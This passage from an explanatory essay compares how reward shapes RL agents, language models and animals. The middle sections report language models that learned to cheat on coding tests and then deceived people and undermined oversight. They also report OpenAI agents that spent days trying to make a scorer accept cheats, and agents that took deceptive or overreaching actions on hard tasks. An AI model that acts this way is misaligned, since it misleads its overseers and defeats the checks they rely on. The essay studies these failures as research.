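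This approach is difficult because it requires the best achievable reward. In a harder task with keys and chests, the researchers estimated that reward from the best score so far, and one regret-based method did worse than standard training. When they calculated the reward exactly, the most flexible method worked in all three tasks, even with only one separating level in 100,000.

A different objective can therefore also narrow the range of behaviours an agent might learn, but here it did so by giving the agent more levels in which the shortcut fails. For this to work, someone must be able to produce such levels and reward the right behaviour in them. That was easy in CoinRun because the researchers already knew which shortcut to block.

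Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid using new rewards. Their algorithm compared the training levels with 50 new ones and proposed two rewards that fitted the training, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose the coin, further training raised the agent's success rate to 71.70%. The algorithm belongs to a company that employs some of the researchers, and they did not publish how it works, so this result is harder to check.

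### Cheating that spreads

CoinRun agents learned the wrong behavior even though their reward was correct. In reward hacking, the reward itself is flawed, so an agent can earn it without doing the intended task, for example by tricking the tests that check its code. User ratings had this kind of flaw when they encouraged flattery in GPT-4o.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on coding tasks where cheating was possible. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in situations unrelated to coding, for example by deceiving people and undermining human oversight. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow bad habit to general misconduct.

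MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with a prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The reward still favored cheating, and the models still learned to cheat. But according to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the cheating did not lead to broader misconduct, and the new prompt prevented this more reliably than the other remedies in the study. The method is now known as inoculation prompting.

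This is close to a fair comparison for studying objectives, because the prompt changed but the reward did not. It is imperfect, since a prompt that permits cheating can also make a model start cheating sooner. A successful cheat earns the same reward whether the model cheats because it has permission or because it disregards what people want. These two dispositions lead to very different behaviour elsewhere, and the prompt seems to have made the first more likely.

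Jose and Stastny, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reproduced both effects. They gave the language model Llama-3.3-70B 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions would fail, and told it about ways to cheat. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end, and it scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on an average of ten measures of misconduct. Models that learned to cheat with a prompt calling it acceptable scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

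Jose and Stastny also tested whether the same message would work if the model learned it before reinforcement learning. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. It then spoke approvingly of cheating, even when challenged. But after the same reinforcement learning, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. The researchers suspect the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misconduct instead of breaking it.

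Other documents had a more predictable effect. When the model was trained on documents saying that AI systems that cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences, and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it made many more moral judgements based on consequences. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone. The model therefore learned different things from the same reward depending on its starting weights, although this result comes from one model in one training environment.

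### Why a prompt might help, and where it fails

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to always speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They think the instruction had made the Spanish unsurprising, so training did little to make the model speak Spanish in general.

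The next-token loss could explain this. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The instruction then lowers the loss for that word from 4.61 to 0.05. A language model computes a score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step raises the score of the actual word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the word's probability. With the instruction, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so the increase is about a twentieth as large. The instruction doesn't make capital letters any more likely, so training still raises their scores by a large amount.

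Like Tan and colleagues, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used supervised training in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate study by a team that included Anthropic researchers. They trained models on coding answers that cheated, with instructions that asked for cheating. When tested without those instructions, the models cheated less than models trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so simply changing the prompt between training and testing was not enough. Wording also mattered in an experiment on flattery, where changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the method much less effective.

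Jose and Stastny report that in one replication attempt, Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested with reinforcement learning.

Even when the method appears to work, it may only restrict the misconduct to particular situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. They then put the same instruction before unrelated questions. When another model had written the training answers, GPT-4.1 gave harmful or hostile answers 21.6% of the time, and an instruction asking for right answers could also trigger the misconduct. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning, the rate was 11.6% and only the original instruction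 triggered the misconduct. In other tests, adding written reasoning to the training answers also reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Dubiński and colleagues found that adding good examples, a more obvious remedy, has the same weakness. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answers like code. The helpful conversations fit equally well with behaving well everywhere and with behaving well except around code, so adding more of them doesn't determine which of the two a model learns. Moving the coins worked in CoinRun because agents that pursued the unwanted goal then lost reward.

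### Whether agents seek the reward itself

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that agents don't necessarily want what their training rewards. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose reward over completing the task if it could have only one. For example, a robot rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimizer if it reliably chose the reward over the pizza.

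Turner's argument depends on how the learning rule uses reward. In the simplest policy-gradient method, a common type of reinforcement learning, each action changes the weights like this:

change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of log p(action)

Here p(action) is the probability the agent gave to the action it took. A positive reward makes that action more likely in similar situations, along with whatever else depends on the same weights. The reward is just a multiplier in the formula, which works even if the agent doesn't represent the reward or want it. Turner therefore expects reward to shape an agent's dispositions without necessarily making the agent want reward.

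CoinRun agents fit this description well. The coin's reward strengthened a tendency to run right, and the agents kept running right when this no longer earned reward. The inoculation results also fit, because the same rewarded cheating led to different dispositions. But neither experiment tests Turner's claim directly, because the agents never had to choose between doing the task and getting reward.

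The argument also depends on the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, an agent that predicts how much reward each plan will bring and picks the plan with the highest prediction is aiming at predicted reward. In 2023, Turner added a note to his essay limiting its argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment.

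Language models raise a further problem for Turner's argument. A CoinRun agent starts training with no information about rewards, but a language model has already been trained on text about them before reinforcement learning begins. If it already reasons about how to score well, training can strengthen that reasoning whenever it leads to higher reward. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

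Recent models sometimes act to influence how they are scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a report by Redwood and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an incident in which OpenAI agents spent days trying to make a scoring program accept cheats. The incident was not a controlled test. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a wider pattern, in which agents with hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to do so. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

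These observations are strong evidence against the view that trained agents are indifferent to scoring, but they do not show that agents value a high score for its own sake. An agent might trick a scorer because it wants the score, because it is trying to finish the task it was given, or because similar tricks worked in training. Several goals can produce the same behaviour, so neither the learning rule nor an observer can distinguish them from that behaviour alone. Turner's definition suggests that researchers could distinguish them by repeatedly offering an agent a choice between credit for an unfinished task and a finished task without credit.

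What reward does to an agent is easiest to distinguish from what the agent seeks once training has ended. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay that takes up Turner's argument, points out that an agent with fixed weights can still act on its goals but no longer learns from the results. People act on their goals and learn from the results at the same time. Someone who eats a good meal in a new restaurant gets what they wanted, and may also come to want to go back.

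## How survival and reproduction become rewards an animal learns from

A person returns to a restaurant because the food tasted good, whether or not the meal improved their chances of having descendants. Natural selection shapes which signals an animal inherits to learn from, such as taste, warmth and pain, and how strongly it responds to them. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes evolution as setting the animal's internal reward function, and learning as finding ways to increase the reward.

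Suppose two birds learn equally fast, but one has inherited a taste for sweet berries and the other a taste for bitter ones, which are poisonous. Both soon learn where to find the berries they like, so the second bird would have been better off learning more slowly. The first bird leaves more descendants, and the taste for sweetness spreads. Its chicks can inherit that taste, but they still have to learn where the bushes are.

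Learning from an incomplete set of rewards can work against selection. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated a population of agents that could have offspring only by choosing to mate. When the agents learned from a reward for energy alone, they lost interest in mating. Adding a separate reward for mating solved the problem.

Hunger and sex are easy to explain in this way, but animals also seem to like exploring. In 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow described monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without outside reward. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to get to one. The appeal of exploring lasts even when no food follows, which counts against the explanation that animals learn to like it because it has led to food. A liking learned that way would fade unless food kept following. Children also explore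 very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such a connection. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude that evolution built these motives in, and try to explain why it would reward behaviour that meets no immediate need.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Their explanation starts with a definition of the best reward function for a given learner:

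r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here r is a candidate reward function, h is the history of a whole life spent learning from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. E averages over the environments the learner might face and over chance events within each life. The learner receives only r and never observes F.

Within its life, a learner searches for behaviour that earns reward. An outer search, carried out by evolution or a researcher, looks for the reward that leads to the fittest lives. One candidate reward copies fitness, for example by giving 1 for every child and 0 otherwise. Because the outer search includes this candidate, the best reward does at least as well as it. Whether another reward does better depends on the learner and its world.

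Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated six-by-six grid, divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Each world had boxes in two of its four corners, where they stayed for the agent's whole life. The agent could move, open a box or eat. An opened box stayed half-open for one step, after which any food in it escaped, so the agent had to eat on the next step. Open boxes closed with a probability of 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of meals the agent ate. The agent was full for one step after a meal and hungry the rest of the time.

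The agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation and corrects the estimate with an error much like δ. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions on them. Each function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes, but ignored the agent's location. A reward function could therefore make opening boxes attractive without indicating where the boxes were.

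Singh and colleagues searched for the best rewards in two kinds of life. In one, closed boxes held food throughout. In the other, which lasted twice as long, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps. The table shows the best rewards they found next to the best rewards that depended only on eating.

| Agent and boxes | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: eating only | Food later: best reward | Food later: eating only |
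|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

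In both kinds of life, the best reward gave a hungry agent more when it had just opened a box than at any other time. This helps when food appears late. During the first half of such a life, an agent with the eating-only reward gets −0.01 on every step, whatever it does. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, its estimate for every action approaches −0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = −1, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another. With the best reward, a hungry step normally gives −0.05, but gives −0.01 when a box is half-open. This difference of 0.04 is enough for the agent to learn the way to the boxes, so it can start eating almost at once when food appears.

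The best reward also led agents to run back and forth between the two boxes. An open box stays open for 10 steps on average, longer than the walk to the other box, so an agent usually gets more food by using both. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but often didn't stop to eat.

The exact reward given for hunger also mattered. The agents' estimates of how much reward each action would bring started close to zero. If hunger gives a small negative reward, every action an agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to actions it hasn't tried. When the reward for hunger was exactly 0, which describes the same goal, agents did much worse, probably because they lacked this push to explore.

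These advantages come from the learner's limits. An agent that already knew how to get food would hardly need a bonus for opening boxes. Q-learning can find the best behaviour for any reward given unlimited experience, but a life of 10,000 steps is too short for that. The best reward therefore depends on how the animal learns as well as on what it needs.

The experiment shows that selection could favour a liking for play, but not that it did so in monkeys. The researchers searched the list of rewards themselves instead of letting a population evolve, and they chose the closing probability so that running between boxes would be worthwhile. They still seem right to conclude, as Barto, Singh and Lewis also argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, that there is no sharp line between doing something for its own sake and doing it for an outside reward. Behaviours differ in how directly they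 lead to reproductive success, and even eating contributes to it only indirectly.

### Creatures that inherit what they value

In the early 1990s, David Ackley and Michael Littman had let simulated selection do this kind of search. Their creatures lived among plants, which they could eat, and carnivores, which could eat them. Each creature inherited two small networks. The action network chose its moves and changed through learning. The evaluation network judged how good the current situation was, and its weights stayed fixed for life. An improvement in this judgement served as the reward:

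reward = evaluation now − evaluation one step ago

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this world and published details missing from the original. In their version, a plant produces an input of 0.67 from three squares away and 0.83 from two. A simplified creature might evaluate its situation by multiplying this input by an inherited weight. If the weight is 1, moving from three squares away to two gives a reward of about 0.17, and the creature becomes more likely to approach plants. If the weight is −1, the same step gives a reward of about −0.17, and the creature learns to avoid plants, even though they are its food.

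Nothing in the program specified that plants were good, but creatures that valued the wrong things tended to die before they could reproduce. In "Artificial Evolution", a chapter of Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, Ackley says he settled on "death" as the teacher because he wanted the least informative one possible.

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) compared simulated creatures that both learned and evolved with creatures that only learned, only evolved, had fixed random weights, or wandered at random. Populations that both learned and evolved survived to the end of the simulation more often than those that did only one. But the paper had no statistical tests, so it is hard to tell how reliable the differences were.

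Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran each condition 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps. Populations that both learned and evolved lasted 1,075.5 steps on average, compared with 1,014.6 for learning alone and 836.9 for evolution alone. Populations with fixed random weights lasted 905.4 steps, and those that wandered randomly lasted 863.8. The step limit makes the advantage of combining learning and evolution over evolution alone look smaller than it is, because 12% of the populations that did both were still alive at the limit, compared with about 2% of those that only evolved.

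This supports the original ranking, but learning contributed more than evolution. Populations lasted about 239 steps longer when learning was added to evolution, but only 61 steps longer when evolution was added to learning. Evolution alone did even worse than random wandering, possibly because 2,000 steps give selection little time to act. The form of the brain also mattered more than inheritance. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable rules, populations that learned and evolved lasted 1,277.1 steps.

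Ackley and Littman kept one successful population running far beyond the original time limit, until it died out. At first, selection preserved the genes for valuing plants more strictly than the genes for approaching them, since a creature that valued plants could learn to approach them. Later, creatures approached plants from birth. Their survival then depended less on the inherited evaluation, and mutations built up in the genes for it. Biologists call the shift from learned to innate behavior the Baldwin effect. The result suggests that selection keeps an inherited evaluation accurate only while the animal still needs to learn from it.

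How quickly the world changes also affects what becomes instinct and what an animal has to learn. In digital organisms, Pontes and colleagues found that patterns that stayed the same across generations favoured reflexes, while those that changed between generations but held steady within a life favoured learning, and a system of values evolved that reinforced this learning. Similarly, in the boxes world, food always came from opening a box, so the reward could include opening boxes, but the boxes' locations differed from life to life, so every agent had to learn them.

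### What fits in a genome

Evolution can give animals innate brain wiring as well as drives, but only as much as the genome can encode. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has one of four forms, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compares the genome's capacity with the size of a complete wiring list. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, which makes 100 trillion synapses. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Listing the target of every synapse would therefore take

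10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if it encoded nothing else. (Zador estimates a factor of at least a million, which is slightly too high if each base pair holds two bits.) The wiring of the worm *C. elegans* would fit in its genome. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so a list of their targets would need only about 58,000 bits, and individuals of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

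A large brain must therefore develop from rules that are much shorter than a list of its connections. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size. But "learn from whatever happens" is also a short rule, so we cannot tell from the arithmetic alone how much of a brain's useful structure comes from wiring rules and how much comes from experience.

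Zador uses animal behaviour to argue for inborn structure. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, and colts walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. The fostering experiment is the strongest of these examples because it separates what the mice inherited from how the adults around them behaved.

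Natural selection should favour inborn skill where possible, since an animal that performs well from birth is less likely to die while learning. But if circumstances change too fast for inborn skills to keep up, an animal that learns can eventually perform better. Zador gives the example of an animal that inherits a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the fruit grows.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested the bottleneck on artificial networks in *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023; journal version 2024). Their "genome" was a small network that took labels for two units of a larger network and produced the weight of the connection between them, so the same few rules generated every weight.

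In a hypothetical example, a layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights. Ten bits are enough to label each unit, so the small network needs 20 inputs for each pair. With 50 units in the middle and one output, it has 20 × 50 + 50 = 1,050 weights, about a thousandth of the number it has to generate. It can produce only patterns with some regularity, not every possible pattern of a million weights.

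Shuvaev and colleagues compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude. Without further training, networks grown from the compressed rules could perform almost as well as fully trained ones. Compression also helped networks learn new tasks on complex problems, but not on simple ones. A genome could therefore plausibly encode a great deal of ability. The results do not show that natural selection would find such rules, because the researchers optimised the small network by gradient descent.

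### Humans as a precedent

AI safety researchers have used human evolution as an analogy for training artificial networks. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues point out that selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but produced people who mostly don't care how common their genes are, some of whom choose not to have children. Similarly, training a network to lower a loss might give it a goal of its own, and pursuing that goal might happen to keep the loss low during training but not later.

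Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objects to analogies between evolution and gradient descent in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Selection changes genes, which set up a brain's learning process and its inborn rewards. The brain then learns for decades, but what it learns does not pass into the genes. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that store what a network has learned, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

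Zador describes the same difference between evolution and learning. By his figures, the human genome has six billion bits for the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, while gradient descent calculates a separate slope for every weight. Fitness could not correct a particular person's goals as they formed, but a training loss can correct a network's goals during training, as long as the wrong goal leads to a higher loss.

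In a separate experiment, Ackley and Littman compared two versions of a program that evolved solutions to problems. In one, individuals passed on only the code they had inherited. In the other, they passed on the improvements they had acquired during their lives, as the naturalist Lamarck believed animals do. Kelly reports that the second version found solutions almost twice as good on complicated problems. Training a network is closer to this second version, so natural selection is a poor guide to how fast or how precisely training works.

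Pope also argues that ancestral and modern humans are different training runs, rather than one trained network moved to a new environment. A CoinRun agent had finished learning before anyone moved the coin, whereas people today grew up with supermarkets and learned to like ice cream by eating it.

Hubinger and colleagues' basic point still holds despite these objections, because one example is enough to show that an optimisation process can produce agents that pursue something other than what it optimises for. CoinRun also shows this without evolution, since gradient descent acted directly on those agents' weights. But we can infer little from the human case about how often this will happen in training, or how far the goals will diverge. Natural selection could not directly correct what individuals learned. Gradient descent can, which removes one cause of divergence, but two goals can still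 earn the same reward throughout training, which is the other cause.

Pope prefers to compare training with what a person learns in a lifetime, and natural selection with the engineers who choose the reward and the architecture. On this comparison, most people's indifference to their fitness is not a failure of training, since fitness was never the reward they learned from. The relevant measure is how closely people's goals match their inborn rewards, and they match only loosely. Many people who like sweet food eat a lot of it, but many also refuse to try a drug because they expect it to be very rewarding.

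Engineers may get better results from a reward that differs from what they want, because it is easier to learn from. The risk is that the agent keeps pursuing that reward after it stops serving its purpose. In the boxes experiment, agents with the best reward spent 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, which was useful only because food came later.

### Pretraining as a kind of evolution

Language models are trained in stages, which suggests comparing pretraining with evolution and the later stages with an animal's life. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quotes an October 2025 interview in which Karpathy said that companies are building "ghosts or spirits", not animals, because they train models to imitate human data and do not run evolution. In the same interview, he also called pretraining "crappy evolution". The two remarks are compatible because pretraining and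 evolution are different processes, but both give a learner a starting point that it could hardly reach by trial and error.

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) similarly treats natural selection as an extra round of optimisation that sets a network's starting state before it learns from its surroundings. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as supervised learning, because a network that starts from random weights has to get from training everything an animal gets from evolution and learning together.

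If pretraining plays this role, the effects of later rewards should depend on earlier training, and they do. In the small artificial world described earlier, reinforcement learning replaced a habit from pretraining only when the agent had enough early successes with the alternative. A pretrained model still differs from a newborn animal, because pretraining sets every weight, including those that store individual facts, while a genome is too small for anything but general rules. Karpathy sees this as a weakness of language models and would like to remove much of the knowledge they gain from pretraining while keeping the abilities.

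Richard Sutton, who helped invent temporal difference learning, doubts that imitation is a useful starting point. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen when it acts. In his view, no action is better than another without a goal, so the model has nothing to have prior knowledge about.

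This seems too strong as a claim about what works, since o1 and later models became better at reasoning when companies added rewards to a pretrained network. But Sutton has identified a real difference between animals and language models. Animals evolved their drives along with their wiring, and selection acted on the two together. Next-word prediction gives a model no counterpart to hunger or curiosity. Its developers choose the rewards afterwards and can change them without repeating the pretraining.

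## What mouse visual cortex learns without reward

Inherited rewards such as sweetness and warmth can teach an animal what to seek, but most of what an animal sees brings no reward. Its visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes sight, might learn from it anyway. When animals learn a visual task, many neurons there change how they respond. Neuroscientists have usually attributed these changes to learning the task, but seeing the same images repeatedly during training might be enough to cause them.

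Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) distinguished between these explanations in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* by showing the same images to mice that gained nothing from telling them apart.

### The same corridors without water

Each mouse ran on a floating ball with its head held still, facing screens that showed two virtual corridors in random order, each four metres long. Photographic textures covered the walls, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in the other. A sound played at a random point in each corridor. The trained mice could get water after the sound, but only in one corridor. After about two weeks, they licked in anticipation in that corridor and mostly did not lick in the other.

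A second group of mice ran through the same corridors for a similar time but never got water there. A third group, also unrewarded, ran through corridors with striped walls, to control for the effects of running in virtual reality. The corridors moved at a fixed speed whenever a mouse was running, so the images passed every mouse at the same rate. The comparison between the trained mice and the second group is close to fair, because both had the same kind of brain and saw the same images.

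The researchers recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at a time, in V1 and the higher visual areas around it. They measured how well each neuron distinguished two corridors:

d′ = (mean response in corridor A − mean response in corridor B) / average standard deviation

A neuron with mean responses of 5 and 3 in the two corridors, and a standard deviation of 4 in each, has a d′ of (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5. The researchers counted a neuron as selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction.

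By the end, more neurons had become selective in the medial areas, a group of higher visual areas towards the midline of the brain. This happened in the trained mice and in the mice that received no water reward, but not in those that had seen stripes. The share of selective neurons in V1 changed little.

The researchers then added a second leaf corridor without water, with walls made from other parts of the same photograph. The trained mice licked there at first but eventually stopped. By then, more neurons in their medial areas distinguished the two leaf corridors than in mice new to the images. The unrewarded mice showed the same increase. The neurons seemed to have learned what the walls looked like rather than the route, since they did not keep the same firing order from the first leaf corridor to the second.

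Reward was therefore unnecessary for most of the change that Zhong and colleagues measured. The groups were small, with four trained and nine unrewarded mice in the main comparison, so the study could have missed a modest extra effect of reward. The unrewarded mice may also have enjoyed running, which could have made the cortex more plastic in general, as neuromodulators can. But it could not have taught them to tell the walls apart, because they ran in both corridors.

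### What only the trained mice had

The anterior visual areas were an exception. In trained mice, a group of neurons there became active in the rewarded corridor and inactive once the water came. To check that these neurons tracked the expectation of water, the researchers compared trials in which the sound came late with trials in which it came early, since a mouse that has to wait longer expects water for longer. The share of neurons that passed this test rose with training but did not rise in the unrewarded mice.

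Licking does not explain the signal, which began to rise seconds before the first lick and dropped after the sound, just as licking increased sharply. In the second leaf corridor, the signal was stronger on trials when the mouse licked, as if the mouse had mistaken the corridor for the rewarded one. The signal looks more like an estimate of coming reward, the V in temporal difference learning, than a reward prediction error. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the brain may use the signal to learn tasks, but they did not block it to test this.

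A separate experiment tested whether exposure without reward helps mice learn a task later. For ten days, 11 mice ran through textured corridors without reward, seven ran through striped corridors, and five did neither. All 23 then trained for five days to find water in one of two textured corridors. The mice that already knew the textures generally learned faster, though all three groups did well by the fifth day.

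The evidence that familiarity with the particular textures helped is weaker than this suggests. On the first day of training, when water came whether or not the mice licked, both groups with virtual reality experience differed from the mice without it but not from each other. The second day was the only one on which the mice that knew the textures did significantly better than those that had seen stripes (p = 0.035). The researchers did not correct for having tested five days. If the days were independent, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about 16% of the time. This experiment's evidence that the change in the cortex speeds up learning is much weaker than the recordings' evidence that exposure causes the change.

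### Pulling together and pushing apart

If reward does not drive most of the change, some form of learning from the images themselves probably does. Artificial networks can do this through contrastive learning, a kind of self-supervised learning.

Training starts by making two altered copies of a photograph, known as views, for example by cropping it in two ways and changing the colours. The network encodes each view as a list of numbers. It does the same with views of other photographs, and a score s measures how similar two lists are. One common version of the loss is

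loss = −log [ e^s(match) / (e^s(match) + sum of e^s(other) over the other images) ]

This has the same form as the next-token loss. The fraction is the probability the network assigns to a view's correct partner among all the candidates.

Suppose the candidates are the matching view and two views of other photographs. If all three scores are 0, the match gets a probability of 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. Raising the match's score to 2 increases its probability to 0.79 and lowers the loss to 0.24. Lowering the other two scores to −2 then reduces the loss to about 0.04. Gradient descent therefore pulls together the encodings of two views of the same photograph and pushes apart those of different photographs.

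A network trained only to give matching views similar encodings could succeed by giving every image the same encoding. The loss above prevents this collapse because identical encodings would make all the scores equal and keep the loss at 1.10. Some versions omit the comparison with other images and prevent the collapse differently, for example by requiring the encodings to vary from image to image.

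The designer still has to choose how to alter the photographs, and the network learns to ignore whatever differs between the two views. If the views differ in colour, for example, it learns that colour doesn't identify an image.

### Which network predicts mouse neurons best

Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, asked which objective produces a network most like mouse visual cortex. They used recordings from mice that had passively viewed 118 natural scenes, 50 times each. They fitted a weighted mix of the network's units to each neuron's responses to half of the scenes, then scored how well it predicted the responses to the other half.

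The table shows the scores for one small network they trained in different ways.

| Training | What the network has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 32.8% |
| Depth prediction | Estimate how far away things are | 33.8% |
| Rotation | Work out the angle of a turned image | 35.6% |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruct the image from a compact code | 36.0% |
| Supervised | Name the category of the object | 36.2% |
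| Contrastive (four versions) | Match two views of one image | 38.0–39.5% |

AlexNet, an older and fairly shallow image network, had the highest score overall, 41.3%, when trained with a contrastive objective. It scored 37.3% when trained to name categories. Because mice differ from each other, predicting one mouse's neurons from those of other mice also gives an imperfect score. The best networks reached about 90% of that score.

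The objective made a difference, but so did other choices. A deeper network, VGG16, scored 26.0% after supervised training on images 224 pixels wide, the usual size in models of primate vision. Reducing the images to 64 pixels wide, closer to a mouse's blurry eyesight, raised the score by about 7 points to 33.2%. Switching from supervised training to a contrastive objective then added fewer than 5 points, bringing it to 37.8%. Even the untrained network in the table achieved most of the contrastive networks' scores, so much of the match comes from the architecture and the fitting.

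Contrastive learning's lead was also small in some comparisons. In a network with six parallel streams, the autoencoder scored 37.3%, 0.3 points below the weakest contrastive version. On a second set of recordings, made with a different technique, the autoencoder beat three of the four contrastive versions in that network.

Nayebi and colleagues also suggest why a mouse might benefit from such an objective. They connected trained networks to a simulated rodent that had to collect rewards in a maze, and trained only the parts that chose its movements. With a contrastive network as its visual system, the rodent earned an average reward of 297, compared with 262 for a network trained to name categories. When they instead trained the visual network in the maze, the rodent earned more with a network that learned directly from reward (462) than with a contrastive one (412). But the contrastive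 network did better when the researchers reused both for other tasks, such as judging the size and position of objects. An animal that can't know in advance which tasks it will face could therefore benefit from learning what things look like before it learns which of them bring reward.

### From a good fit to an objective

We can't conclude that mouse visual cortex uses a contrastive objective, because there is considerable evidence that a visual cortex with a different objective might look the same.

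Nayebi and colleagues note that in earlier work on primates, contrastive and supervised networks predicted neural responses about equally well. Conwell and colleagues (2024), in a large comparison cited in *Beyond the reducing valve*, found much the same for human visual cortex across very different models. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, even found a match with large language models, but it would be odd to infer from this that visual cortex learns from text.

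One reason might be that all these networks learn similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks with different objectives, architectures and data are converging on a shared representation. For each image, they listed the images that each of 78 vision models encoded most similarly, then measured how much the lists from different models overlapped. Models that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than weak models did.

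One proposed explanation is that few representations work for many tasks at once, so the more tasks a network learns, the fewer representations remain possible. Larger networks are also more likely to find a good solution, and networks of any size tend towards simple solutions.

For one idealised case, Huh and colleagues derive the end point. Take a contrastive learner that treats two things as a match if they occur close together in time. Its loss is lowest when the similarity of their encodings equals, up to a constant,

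log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose leaves and bark each appear in a tenth of all scenes. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1% of scenes, and the formula would give log 1 = 0. If they appear together in 5%, it gives log 5, or about 1.61. This value depends only on how often things occur together in the world, so two learners that reached the optimum would agree even if one had images and the other had words. But the proof requires each kind of observation to capture everything about an event, and a caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph.

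If the hypothesis is right, many objectives would produce a good match with the brain, so we cannot infer the brain's objective from such a match. Evidence from human brain scans supports this. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, broke down the representations of many different networks into separate dimensions and found that the most brain-like dimensions were the ones the networks shared. Reducing each network to fewer than ten shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain, so the parts of a network that reflect its particular objective contributed little to the match.

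### How far networks really agree

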